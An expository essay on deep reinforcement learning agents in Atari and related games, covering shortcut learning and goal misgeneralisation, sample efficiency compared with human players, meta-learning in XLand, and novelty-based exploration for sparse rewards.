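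*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large networks trained on different data are converging on the same model of reality. If that is right, an agent could train in a good enough learned simulator and then act in the real world without further learning. The interviewer pointed out to Sutton and Javed that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers build those simulators and fix them whenever they don't match reality, and that an agent ought to do this itself. This implies that the approach works where someone can pay for the engineers.

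Atari games cannot settle the disagreement, because they are small compared with the networks that learn to play them. DQN's network has more than a million weights, far more numbers than the console can hold in its working memory. A network that has mastered Breakout can also stop learning without getting worse at it, because the game does not change.

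## Small changes to a game the agent has mastered

A person playing Breakout can carry on if the paddle moves up slightly or the bricks change colour, but a network that has mastered the original game often can't. Coping with such changes is called generalisation within a game. It requires much less than transfer to a different game, because the controls, the aim and most of the rules stay the same.

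Researchers usually test how an agent handles small changes to a game by training it on the ordinary game, freezing its weights, and running it on a changed version. When the agent fails, a common explanation is shortcut learning. In training, the agent comes to rely on a feature that accompanies success in the ordinary game but isn't needed for it. The shortcut stops working when the game is changed so that the feature no longer accompanies success.

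### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent plays against a built-in opponent that moves its paddle up and down to stay level with the ball. The screen therefore shows the ball's height both directly and, roughly, through the height of the opponent's paddle.

In Pong, an agent could return the ball by keeping its paddle level with the ball or with the opponent's paddle. Against the opponent used in training, both rules win points at nearly the same rate. Only reward shapes the policy, so training does little to favor the first rule. It may even favor the second, because the opponent's paddle is large and steady while the ball flickers.

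*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a Pong agent that had learned to rely on its opponent's paddle. The researchers built agents that first turn the screen into readable quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and then choose an action from those quantities alone, so people can read the rule an agent has learned. The Pong agent's rule depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the researchers suggested this was because the ball flickers. To check, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, which removes the cue without changing the task of returning the ball.

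In another variant of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This should make the game easier for a player who watches the ball, since the opponent reacts late to the next shot. But in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained on ordinary Pong fail to catch the ball against this opponent. If an agent keeps its paddle level with the opponent's, it now waits wherever the opponent stopped.

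For agents that learn directly from pixels, this explanation is an inference, because nobody can read their networks as a set of rules. Their failure is consistent with the shortcut, but a network that performs badly on any unfamiliar screen would also fail. Recording the paddle's position could distinguish the two, since an agent using the shortcut should keep returning to the opponent's height. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead examines the network itself, tracking how much attention an agent gives to each object on the screen and relating this to how well the agent copes with an altered Breakout. The study covers four algorithms, with ten agents each, and repeats the Breakout test after every million steps of training.

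### Altered Breakout and other early tests

The best-known early test used Breakout. In 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues at Vicarious, a Californian AI company, trained A3C, a successor to DQN, on the ordinary game and then changed the layout. In one version they moved the paddle slightly higher, and in another they put a wall across the middle of the screen. A3C played much worse on the changed versions. The team's own system, which was given the objects on the screen as input and learned rules of cause and effect between them, coped with the changes without further training.

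Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, used this result in his 2018 essay *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* to dispute the claim that DeepMind's agent had worked out that tunnelling through the wall was the best way to play. He argued that the agent had no idea what a wall or a tunnel was and had only learned what to do in particular situations, and he cited the altered games as evidence that such solutions are superficial. The evidence is a little indirect, because Kansky's team tested A3C and the tunnelling claim was about DQN, but both learn from the same kind of experience.

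Many Atari cartridges contain several modes and difficulty settings, which Marlos Machado and colleagues made available in their 2017 revision of ALE. The next year, Jesse Farebrother, Machado and Michael Bowling trained DQN in the default mode of a few games and tested it in the others. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the other modes change the traffic. DQN often did badly in modes that a person would recognise at once as the same game. Two standard ways of discouraging a network from memorising its training data improved the results in some modes. One penalises large weights, and the other randomly switches off some of the network's units during training.

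The games' own designers made these modes, so no one can complain that a critic built the test to make the agent fail. But some modes are harder than the default, and people also do worse when a game gets harder.

### Easier versions of 17 games

Delfosse and colleagues dealt with this problem by making the games easier. Their collection of variants, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the emulated console's memory while a game runs. One variant stops the cars in Freeway, so the chicken only has to walk across. Another removes the monkeys that get in the player's way in Kangaroo. Some variants change only the colours.

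The team trained agents with several algorithms on the ordinary games, for 200 million frames each, the same amount as DQN had. They then tested the agents on easier variants of 17 games without further training. Their measure, called performance change, is

$$\text{performance change} = \frac{M_{\text{variant}} - M_{\text{original}}}{|M_{\text{original}}|}$$

where $M$ is the agent's margin over random play, meaning its score minus the score of random play in the same version of the game. The measure gives the change in that margin as a share of what it was. With invented numbers for Pong, suppose an agent scores 20 in the original and −10 in the variant, while random play scores −20 in both. The margin falls from 40 to 10, and the performance change is (10 − 40) ÷ 40, or −0.75. The agent has lost three quarters of its advantage over random play. A player who gains from an easier game should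 have a positive value.

Human volunteers played 15 of the games and improved clearly on 11. IMPALA, an agent that learns from many copies of a game running in parallel, was the most robust of the deep networks, but it lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the same 15 games.

Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. These agents mostly coped when only the colours changed, as one would expect if colour isn't part of their input. When the gameplay changed, they also mostly failed, so trouble interpreting pixels can't be the whole problem. An agent that receives the exact position of every car in Freeway can still have a policy that only works when the cars move.

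The preprint's main text reports 134 human participants, but an appendix describes 160 people, of whom the team kept 128. The preprint also gives the number of variants as 30 in one place and lists 32 in another. No corrected version had appeared by January 2026. Differences this small are very unlikely to turn a gain on 11 games into a loss, but they make the exact figures somewhat less reliable.

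In Kangaroo, an agent could lose much of its score when the monkeys are removed, even if it plays exactly as before. The player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo, but agents tend to stay low down and collect points by punching monkeys, and those points disappear with the monkeys. The loss therefore doesn't show that the change confused the agent. It does show that the agent never learned to make the rescue, but this is the same problem as with the Bank Heist agent that kept collecting the same bonus, where the score rewards something other than the game's purpose.

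A second project from the same group tests whether the method of changing the games mattered. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit a game's rules directly instead of tampering with its memory. They trained agents on 15 of the rewritten games with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, and tested them on modified versions. Performance fell on most modifications and rarely improved. In several games, the agents failed even when only the objects' appearance changed.

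This makes it unlikely that the HackAtari results are a side effect of overwriting memory. The test is less demanding in other respects. The PPO agents trained for 10 million steps, or about 40 million frames, a fifth as many as the HackAtari agents. They also trained without sticky actions, the random repeats that discourage an agent from memorising a routine. Longer training with sticky actions might have produced agents that cope better with changes, although the HackAtari agents failed even with their longer training.

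Delfosse and colleagues report in the JAXtari paper that small differences in a game's implementation or random number generation are also enough to stop a trained policy from carrying over between versions. For this reason, they did not try to make agents interchangeable between the original emulator and their own versions of the games.

### New levels and a coin that moved

An agent that has seen only one version of a game has had no chance to learn which details can change. One remedy is to vary the game during training. Procgen, a set of 16 games that Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2019, does this by generating levels automatically. Researchers can train an agent on a fixed number of levels and test it on new ones.

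Agents trained on only a few levels did well on those levels and badly on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents typically needed to train on 500 to 1,000 different levels, and in some games as many as 10,000, before they could play new ones well. That is a lot by human standards. A fixed Atari game gives an agent only one version to train on.

CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, also shows that variety helps only with the features that vary. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The layout changes from level to level, but the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

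The paper distinguishes two kinds of failure. An agent that dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level has failed in capability. An agent that skilfully avoids every obstacle but runs past the coin is still capable but pursues the wrong goal, which the researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In every training level, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned exactly the same reward, so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals.

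The two failures are hard to distinguish by success rate alone. The standard agent in *CoinRun* (2023) trained on 100,000 levels and still reached the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. Some of these successes may be accidental, because an agent can run into a coin that lies on its route. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the researchers thought the small difference might come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

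Modest variation in the coin's position during training can solve the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers repeated the experiment with the training coins placed at random within the last fifth of each level. The agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one. Running to the end wall was no longer a reliable way to get the reward during training, because the coin was not always there.

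*CoinRun* also describes an agent called ACE, which trained with the coin in its usual place and then continued learning in the changed levels without receiving any reward there. In a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, ACE turned back for the coin. So an agent may not need new rewards to stop relying on a shortcut. Examples in which the two possible goals require different actions can help, provided the algorithm uses them.

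### Did the agents learn the game?

Marcus concluded from altered Breakout that the agent had not really learned what it seemed to have learned. Whether that follows depends on what counts as learning a game. An agent that beats the built-in Pong opponent by 19 points has learned a policy that wins at Pong, which is all it was trained to do. The altered games test the stronger claim that the policy depends on the ball, the paddle and how one bounces off the other, all of which stay the same when the opponent stands still. The results are strong evidence against that claim, at least for ordinary agents trained on a single fixed version of a game.

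Agents fail on altered screens because those screens are unlike anything in training. Overwriting a game's memory can produce situations that the real game never reaches, where a network's output is close to arbitrary. This is a weak reason to call the tests unfair, because a motionless opponent disrupts only a policy that uses the opponent to locate the ball. Agents can also fail in situations that occur in the ordinary game. DQN's play in Alien, for instance, collapsed when it started from positions that a human player had reached.

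The comparison with people is easier to criticize. People already know that a stationary car won't run anyone over, which gives them an advantage unrelated to how they learned the game. They also keep learning during the test, while the agent's weights are frozen. A touch typist who slows down badly when two keys are swapped has still learned to type, and she can get used to the new layout with practice, which a frozen agent can't do. The human results therefore show that the easier versions really are easier for someone with ordinary knowledge, but not that a person would have learned a more robust policy from the same 200 million frames alone.

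A more informative test would be to let the agent keep training on the variant and measure how much play it needs to recover. Farebrother and colleagues did something similar with game modes, and found that networks trained with the measures against memorising were a better starting point for learning a new mode than networks trained without them. An agent that recovers after a few minutes of play has kept most of what it learned, whatever its first score on the variant. If it needs as much play as a new network, it could reuse very little of its original training.

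The evidence from varied training indicates that the agent is missing information, which longer training on the same game doesn't supply. An agent that plays ordinary Pong for another 200 million frames sees the same opponent following the same ball, and gets almost no information about which of the two matters. But the CoinRun experiment suggests that the information can be easy to supply, since moving the coin around within the last fifth of a level was enough. The failures therefore don't show that RL can only learn shortcuts. Delfosse and colleagues conclude more narrowly in the HackAtari preprint that training and testing in the same environment is not enough to produce human-like intelligence, and their evidence supports this.

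Varied training on Atari has also become faster to try. On a single graphics processor, JAXtari can train a PPO agent from pixels for 100 million steps, equal to 400 million frames, in less than an hour. Delfosse and colleagues note that researchers could randomly change the rules and pictures throughout training, a technique called domain randomisation. The JAXtari paper doesn't report any agents trained that way, so it doesn't show how far variation would close the gap on these games. Agents might learn to handle the variants they trained on and still fail on other kinds of change, as CoinRun agents did after training on varied layouts with the coin always in the same place.

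Domain randomisation also depends on a designer who thinks of the right changes. The CoinRun agents looked fine until someone moved the coin, and the opponent's paddle in Pong drew attention only because one agent had a readable rule. The JAXtari team has written 14 modifications for Bank Heist, including red police cars, moving banks and unlimited petrol, but none yet for Asterix.

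## Learning speed and prior knowledge

A person who plays an unfamiliar game already knows what a car or a ladder is, which helps her learn the game quickly. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. Researchers measure this either by counting the frames a learner needs to reach a set score or by comparing scores after a set number of frames. Neither measure includes computing time, and a program can spend days processing an hour of play.

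DQN played each game for about 926 hours, or 39 days (200 million frames at 60 a second). The professional tester practised each game for about two hours, so DQN had more than 460 times as much experience. DQN also trained on each frame about eight times on average, because it repeatedly sampled old frames from its replay memory.

### The Frostbite argument

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) uses the game Frostbite to argue that people and DQN learn in different ways. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Each white floe the player lands on adds a piece and turns blue. The player must avoid the water, geese and bears, and enter the finished igloo before time runs out.

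After 39 days of play, DQN reached less than 10% of the tester's level. A later variant with more selective replay reached 83%, but it was at only 19% after 116 hours and below 3.5% after two hours. Random play scores about 1.5%. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and both beat the tester's average of 4,335 points within 20 minutes of practice, with best scores of 7,810 and 6,710.

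Results from two cognitive scientists playing a game they had chosen to write about are weak evidence on their own. Daley and Amato's re-run of DQN reached 59.5% in Frostbite, which makes DQN's original low score less certain too. But the re-run also used 200 million frames, so it doesn't reduce the difference in learning speed.

Lake and colleagues attribute people's fast learning to knowledge that appears early in childhood. This knowledge includes intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects are solid and persist. It also includes intuitive psychology, the understanding that others have goals, which lets a child watching an expert play work out which objects are good from what the expert's character seeks and avoids. People also build causal models, or models of what causes what, and use them to plan. A newcomer to Frostbite may wrongly guess that fish are harmful, but corrects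 that guess for all fish after colliding with one.

People can also adapt to new goals more flexibly than DQN. A person who can play Frostbite can, on request, try for the lowest possible score, touch every floe exactly once, or beat a friend by only a little. DQN has learned which actions raise one particular score, so it would need retraining for each new goal. This is a stronger objection to DQN than its slow learning, because a faster version of the same algorithm would have the same problem.

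### How quickly newcomers learn

For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online who were not cognitive scientists. They assigned each participant an Atari game that the participant had never played, explained only which keys to use, and asked them to play for at least 15 minutes. Frostbite had 71 players, and Venture, Amidar and Stargunner had 18 or 19 each.

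People beat random play within the first minute. In every game but Amidar, they reached the professional tester's level within the 15 minutes. In all four games, they took only a few minutes to pass the score that an improved version of DQN had after 115 hours. The learning curves somewhat overstate people's performance because they show each player's best score so far, while the tester's figure is an average over many games. First games of Frostbite averaged only 356 points. But this difference in scoring can't account for the gap between a few minutes and 115 hours.

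The team then varied what new groups knew about Frostbite. One group played with the birds, fish and other creatures blurred into coloured blobs, and scored 417 points in the first game, not significantly different from the earlier 356. Players who had read the original manual averaged 1,848, and those who had watched someone else play for less than a minute and a half averaged 1,144. Watching might have helped only by giving people good moves to copy, but the manual contained none. Tsividis and colleagues take the manual's effect as a hint that people build a model of the game and plan with it.

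### Redrawing a game to hide its meaning

The blurred version left the water, ice and igloo recognisable, so players could still use most of what they knew. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) limited the use of prior knowledge much more in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a platform game in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. Then they redrew it in several versions with the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

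| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with patterns resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Patterned space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
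| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

Players saved time by recognizing the key, but they saved more by knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did so when both were drawn as plain blocks. When decoys hid the blocks, players no longer knew where to look.

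Dubey and colleagues tested whether redrawn games were simply harder to see by running an RL agent on redrawn versions of a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. The agent gave itself extra reward for events it failed to predict. Its learning speed didn't change significantly when the team hid the meaning of objects, the objects themselves, or which surfaces could be walked on. It took nearly twice as long to learn when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because convolutional layers treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. So DQN's kind of network has a prior, though a much weaker one than a person's. The comparison is limited because the team averaged only the successful runs.

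The results also suggest that visual knowledge explains only part of the human advantage. Hiding all the visual clues made people about eleven times slower. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent needed about four million, more than 1,300 times as many. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but it suggests that much of the gap has other causes. With the visual clues hidden, players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. Turning the game on its side raised the time to nearly three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. People may also have a better way of learning from each attempt, which changing the graphics can't test.

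A strong prior can also be wrong. In another small game, the team drew a robot and a princess and hid rewards in the empty space. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### EMPA, a program that builds theories

If people learn games quickly because of their prior assumptions, a program with similar assumptions should learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such a program, called EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). The study compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, with each game played by 20 people. Every object appeared as a block of one colour, so neither people nor programs could rely on recognising familiar objects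 such as keys.

EMPA receives a list of objects, their positions and their collisions rather than pixels. It looks for a set of rules that explains what has happened, written in a small language for describing games. A rule might state that the player's character pushes a red block on contact, or that the player wins when no blue blocks remain. If $\theta$ now stands for a set of rules, $s$ for the observed situations and $a$ for the actions, EMPA ranks candidates by Bayes' rule:

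$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\,p(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is high if the rules predict what EMPA observed, and the second is the probability of the rules before any play. EMPA starts by treating all rule sets as equally likely, so their ranking depends on how well they explain the evidence. It then looks for informative experiences, usually by bringing together kinds of objects it hasn't yet seen touch. To plan, it simulates sequences of actions under its best current rules and searches for one that wins the game or provides new information.

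To measure learning efficiency, written $\kappa$ (kappa), the team multiplied the share of a game's levels that a player won by the number of levels won per step. For a player who wins $w$ of a game's $n$ levels in $t$ steps,

$$\kappa = \frac{w}{n} \times \frac{w}{t}$$

A hypothetical player who wins all five levels of a game in 500 steps scores 1 × 5/500, or 0.01. A player who wins only two levels in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000, about 3,000 times less.

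EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a close relative of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN won the first level as quickly as people did, but it needed 250,000 steps to win two levels and had not won the other three after a million. When the team replaced EMPA's planned exploration with mostly random choices, EMPA failed badly on games that required a long series of steps before any success.

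These results show how valuable the right assumptions are, but EMPA had two large advantages. Its input already listed the objects, so it did not have to learn to detect them. The games were also written in the same language that EMPA used for its theories. With ten kinds of object, that language can describe more than 10^37 different games, but the correct rules were always among those EMPA could represent, or close to them. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work for games that fit the language less well. They also say they don't regard Double DQN as a serious rival account of human learning, since it wasn't designed to be one.

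### Can better engineering close the gap?

Many RL researchers regard slow learning as a fault of early algorithms that better ones can fix. The usual test is Atari 100k, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019. An agent gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent plays each game for 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes. That is about as long as the professional tester practiced, and one five-hundredth of DQN's training time.

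Kaiser's agent, SimPLe, learned to predict the game's next frames and practised mostly in that simulation. Its median human-normalised score was about 14%. In 2021, EfficientZero reached a median of about 109%. Like SimPLe, it learns a model of the game, but it uses the model to look ahead through possible sequences of actions before each move.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) then showed that an agent, BBF, could reach this range without a world model for planning. BBF builds on the DQN family but uses a much larger network. It makes eight training updates for every decision, while DQN made one for every four. Reusing a small amount of data this heavily normally makes a network fit its early experience too closely, so BBF periodically resets part of its network towards random weights. It also learns to predict how it will internally represent future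 screens, so it can learn even when the score doesn't change. Training takes about six hours per game on a single graphics processor.

Making the network larger does not produce the gain by itself. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, widened BBF's network until it had about five times as many weights, and its score fell from 0.84 to 0.72, where 1 is the human level. When they averaged the predictions of five BBF networks, the score rose to 0.96, but this took about eight times as much computation. These runs used fewer updates per decision than BBF's best setting. The results are evidence against the idea that larger networks alone will remove the limits.

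The current record is hard to name because papers compare different sets of agents. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2 as the record holder, whose creators reported a median of about 129% in 2024. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 104.5% and the best results in its comparison, which leaves out EfficientZero V2. Despite a median above 100%, the paper's agent passed the human tester's score in only 14 of the 26 games, against 12 for BBF.

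Agents' scores relative to human play vary greatly between games. *NASDAQ* (2026) describes an agent of the same name, a relative of DQN that learns to predict the game's dynamics. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, its average scores are about 624% in Boxing, 9% in Amidar and 3% in Bank Heist, using the human and random scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. Many papers now report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This prevents Boxing from dominating the result, but an agent could score nothing in six of the 26 games without lowering its interquartile mean.

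The test also leaves out the games where rewards are hardest to find. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that its 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory, and Montezuma's Revenge isn't among them. A record score on Atari 100k therefore doesn't show how much worse the same agent would do on those games. Freeway, which is included, gives some idea of the problem, because the chicken earns a point only when it crosses the whole road. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports that random play will almost certainly never do this within the budget. Its creators changed a setting for Freeway alone, so that the agent kept to its preferred action instead of wandering. Chen and colleagues also tested their agent on Procgen's generated levels, with 25 million steps of training. It improved most in games with frequent rewards, while Heist and Maze, where rewards are rare, remained difficult.

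Even so, the engineering reply is well supported. Within about eight years of DQN, agents could match or beat its typical score with one five-hundredth of the experience, without being told about keys or ladders. Agents can therefore learn many Atari games in two hours without the human ingredients that Lake and colleagues list. But two hours is how long the tester practised, and people need less time to become competent. Most of the newcomers' progress in the 2017 study came within 15 minutes, or about 13,500 decisions at DQN's pace. A BBF network that has mastered Frostbite in two hours also still can't try for the lowest score when asked.

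### Is the comparison fair?

Much of what the human players knew came from evolution and childhood, so counting only their two hours of practice leaves out most of their training. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has about 117,000 hours of experience, compared with about 45,000 for all 49 DQN networks together. Evolution's contribution is harder to count, but it includes a visual system that is ready to learn about objects within months of birth.

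The objection is correct if the aim is to compare learning algorithms. A newborn baby would be a fairer comparison for an untrained network, and would do badly at Frostbite. François Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for what a learner already knows. Lake and colleagues accept the point in their reply to a reviewer who raised it, writing that people "never start completely from scratch". They claim that a learner needs prior knowledge before meeting a new task, whether or not that knowledge is innate.

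Counting the experience and evolution behind a person's learning speed makes DQN look less slow by comparison, but it does little to extend the range of human tasks DQN can cover. A person's 117,000 hours of experience help with every new game, job and kitchen she encounters, while DQN's 926 hours in Breakout help only with Breakout. An employer who needs a worker to learn a new procedure by the afternoon still needs a fast learner, even if that speed comes from evolution. The comparison does show that a machine might also learn quickly if it first acquired knowledge it could reuse across tasks.

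### Learning the prior from many tasks

Meta-learning tries to produce such a prior by training an agent on a great many tasks, so that it becomes good at learning new ones. In the version most relevant to game playing, learning happens at two speeds. Over months of simulated experience, RL slowly adjusts the network's weights. Within a single new task, the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts by using its memory of what has happened so far. If $p(M)$ is the range of training tasks and $R_k$ is the return on attempt $k$ at the same task, training seeks the weights $\theta$ that maximise

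$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(\theta)\right]$$

which is the average, over tasks, of the total return across all $K$ attempts. Because the later attempts count too, an agent can gain by spending the first one finding out how the task works. No one has to program this curiosity. Training favours it whenever the information pays off later.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates its own landscapes and games. The agent receives its goal as an input. Goals are simple relations between objects and players, such as standing near a purple ball or keeping an opponent out of sight. The final agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. Each trained for 200 billion steps, about 4,000 times as many decisions as DQN made while training on one Atari game. They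 could then make progress in nearly all the new games that the system generated for testing, and in hand-designed ones such as hide-and-seek. This answers part of the Frostbite argument, because the agents can accept a new goal without retraining, as long as someone can state it in XLand's terms.

DeepMind's 2023 paper *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* introduced AdA (Adaptive Agent) and added hidden rules to XLand, such as one that turns two objects into a third when they touch. AdA had to discover the rules by experiment. In one task, the right pair of objects produced what it needed and a wrong pair vanished, so it had to remember its mistakes from one attempt to the next. On tasks held out from training, AdA's score rose over as many as 13 attempts while its weights stayed fixed. On a set of hand-designed tasks, it improved over a few minutes of play, about as quickly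 as human players did.

The method included a curriculum that kept choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. It also needed a large memory network, and Schwarzer and colleagues note that the team reached 265 million weights only by having larger networks first learn from smaller ones.

AdA is the best evidence that Atari-style learning can produce something like the human prior. It learned from images and rewards in a simulator, without human recordings or a hand-written theory of objects, and ended up testing hypotheses much as EMPA does. But its tasks vary little in the ways that matter for transfer. XLand can generate more than 10^40 tasks, but they all share the same kinds of object, physics and way of moving, so a held-out task is a new combination of familiar parts. AdA's experience contains nothing about what a bank or a joke is, and the results don't show that it could learn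 Frostbite any faster than an untrained network.

Slow learning is a problem mainly because it requires an impractical amount of experience. A learner that can play through enough deaths will eventually discover that spikes kill and keys open doors. Better algorithms have reduced the experience needed within Atari by a factor of hundreds, and meta-learning moves most of it to an earlier stage that many later tasks can share. Tasks outside the training range still require a lot of experience, and widening that range means building simulators for far more of the world, unless the prior knowledge comes from recorded human text and video. A simulator could teach conventions that people invented, such as the meaning of a road sign, only if its designers had included them.

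## Finding rewards that are rarely met

An agent can learn from a reward only after it has received one. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent doesn't yet know, in case they lead to something better. Exploration is easy in most Atari games because an agent acting at random soon hits a brick or shoots an alien. In a game with sparse reward, the score changes so rarely that an agent may play for hours without scoring, and DQN's training targets then contain no real reward.

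In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) give the example of a household robot that earns a reward only when it reaches the coffee machine. Its designer could reward it for getting closer, but the robot might then go down a dead end next to the machine and stay there, because turning back would lower its reward. Because extra rewards can mislead an agent in this way, many researchers try to build agents that cope with sparse rewards.

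### How far random trial gets

Suppose a reward requires 20 steps in a row, each with one particular action out of 18. The chance that a random sequence succeeds is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{18}\right)^{20} \approx 8 \times 10^{-26}$$

or about once in 10^25 attempts. At four frames per action, an emulator running at 6,000 frames a second could make 75 attempts a second. A million such emulators would need about five billion years.

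This calculation doesn't apply directly to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. Many sequences reach the key, because the player can pause, take a slightly different path or press a button that does nothing. If half of the 18 actions were acceptable at each of the 20 steps, random play would succeed about once in a million attempts. But most early mistakes kill the character, so the agent can't wander until it happens to touch the key.

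*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent finds this key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. DQN made about 50 million decisions per game, so it may well have found the key occasionally. But a rare success has little effect on training, because DQN replays each stored step only about eight times on average before discarding it.

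Later agents without any special exploration method reliably scored about 2,500 points. The greater difficulty comes after the first key, when even a perfect player needs hundreds of steps between rewards.

### Rewarding novelty

Many remedies add a bonus to the score whenever the agent reaches something new. The simplest version counts the agent's visits to each situation and adds a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits, so the bonus shrinks with each one. Plain counting fails in Atari because moving one enemy by a pixel makes a new screen, so nearly every count stays at zero.

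Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate called a pseudo-count. Their agent has a statistical model that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens it has seen so far. Let $\rho$ (rho) be that probability before the model learns from the current screen, and $\rho'$ the probability afterwards. A model that simply counted would give $N/n$ before and $(N+1)/(n+1)$ after, where $n$ is the number of screens seen. Solving these two equations for $N$ gives

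$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

As an example with invented numbers, if the model's probability for a screen rises from 2/10 to 3/11 after it sees that screen, the pseudo-count is 2. Seeing a familiar screen barely raises its probability, so its pseudo-count is high. A new screen that resembles many old ones also gets a high pseudo-count, whereas plain counting would give it zero. The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N}+0.01}$, where $\hat{N}$ is the pseudo-count, so it was 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100.

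The agent learned to travel through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, when most published agents still averaged close to zero.

Random network distillation, the method that Burda and colleagues introduced, measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. Its output for a given screen, $f(x)$, has no meaning, but it is always the same. The second network, $\hat{f}$, learns to reproduce that output on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is its error:

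$$i(x) = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The second network's error is small for screens like those it has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. With this error as a bonus reward, the agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without it. The human average in this comparison was 4,753, slightly above the 4,367 in the DQN table. Most of the experiments used about two billion frames, ten times as many as DQN had. One run visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and scored 17,500.

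The agent rarely finished the level because doing so requires saving two keys for the last room, which is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. The player must therefore leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate points for opening them. The novelty bonus gave the agent too little incentive to do this. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method handles local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not exploration that requires coordinated decisions over a long time.

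### The noisy TV problem

Some bonuses reward an agent for failing to predict what happens next. If such an agent comes across a television showing static, it can never learn to predict the picture, so the bonus never fades and the agent has a reason to keep watching. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested agents in a simulated maze containing a TV whose channel they could change. The paper reports that the TV slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently.

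The same thing can happen without a television. Burda and colleagues tried such a prediction bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, averaging 400 points. Because of sticky actions, it never learned to predict reliably whether its next step would cross the boundary. Random network distillation avoids this trap because the output it predicts depends only on the current screen.

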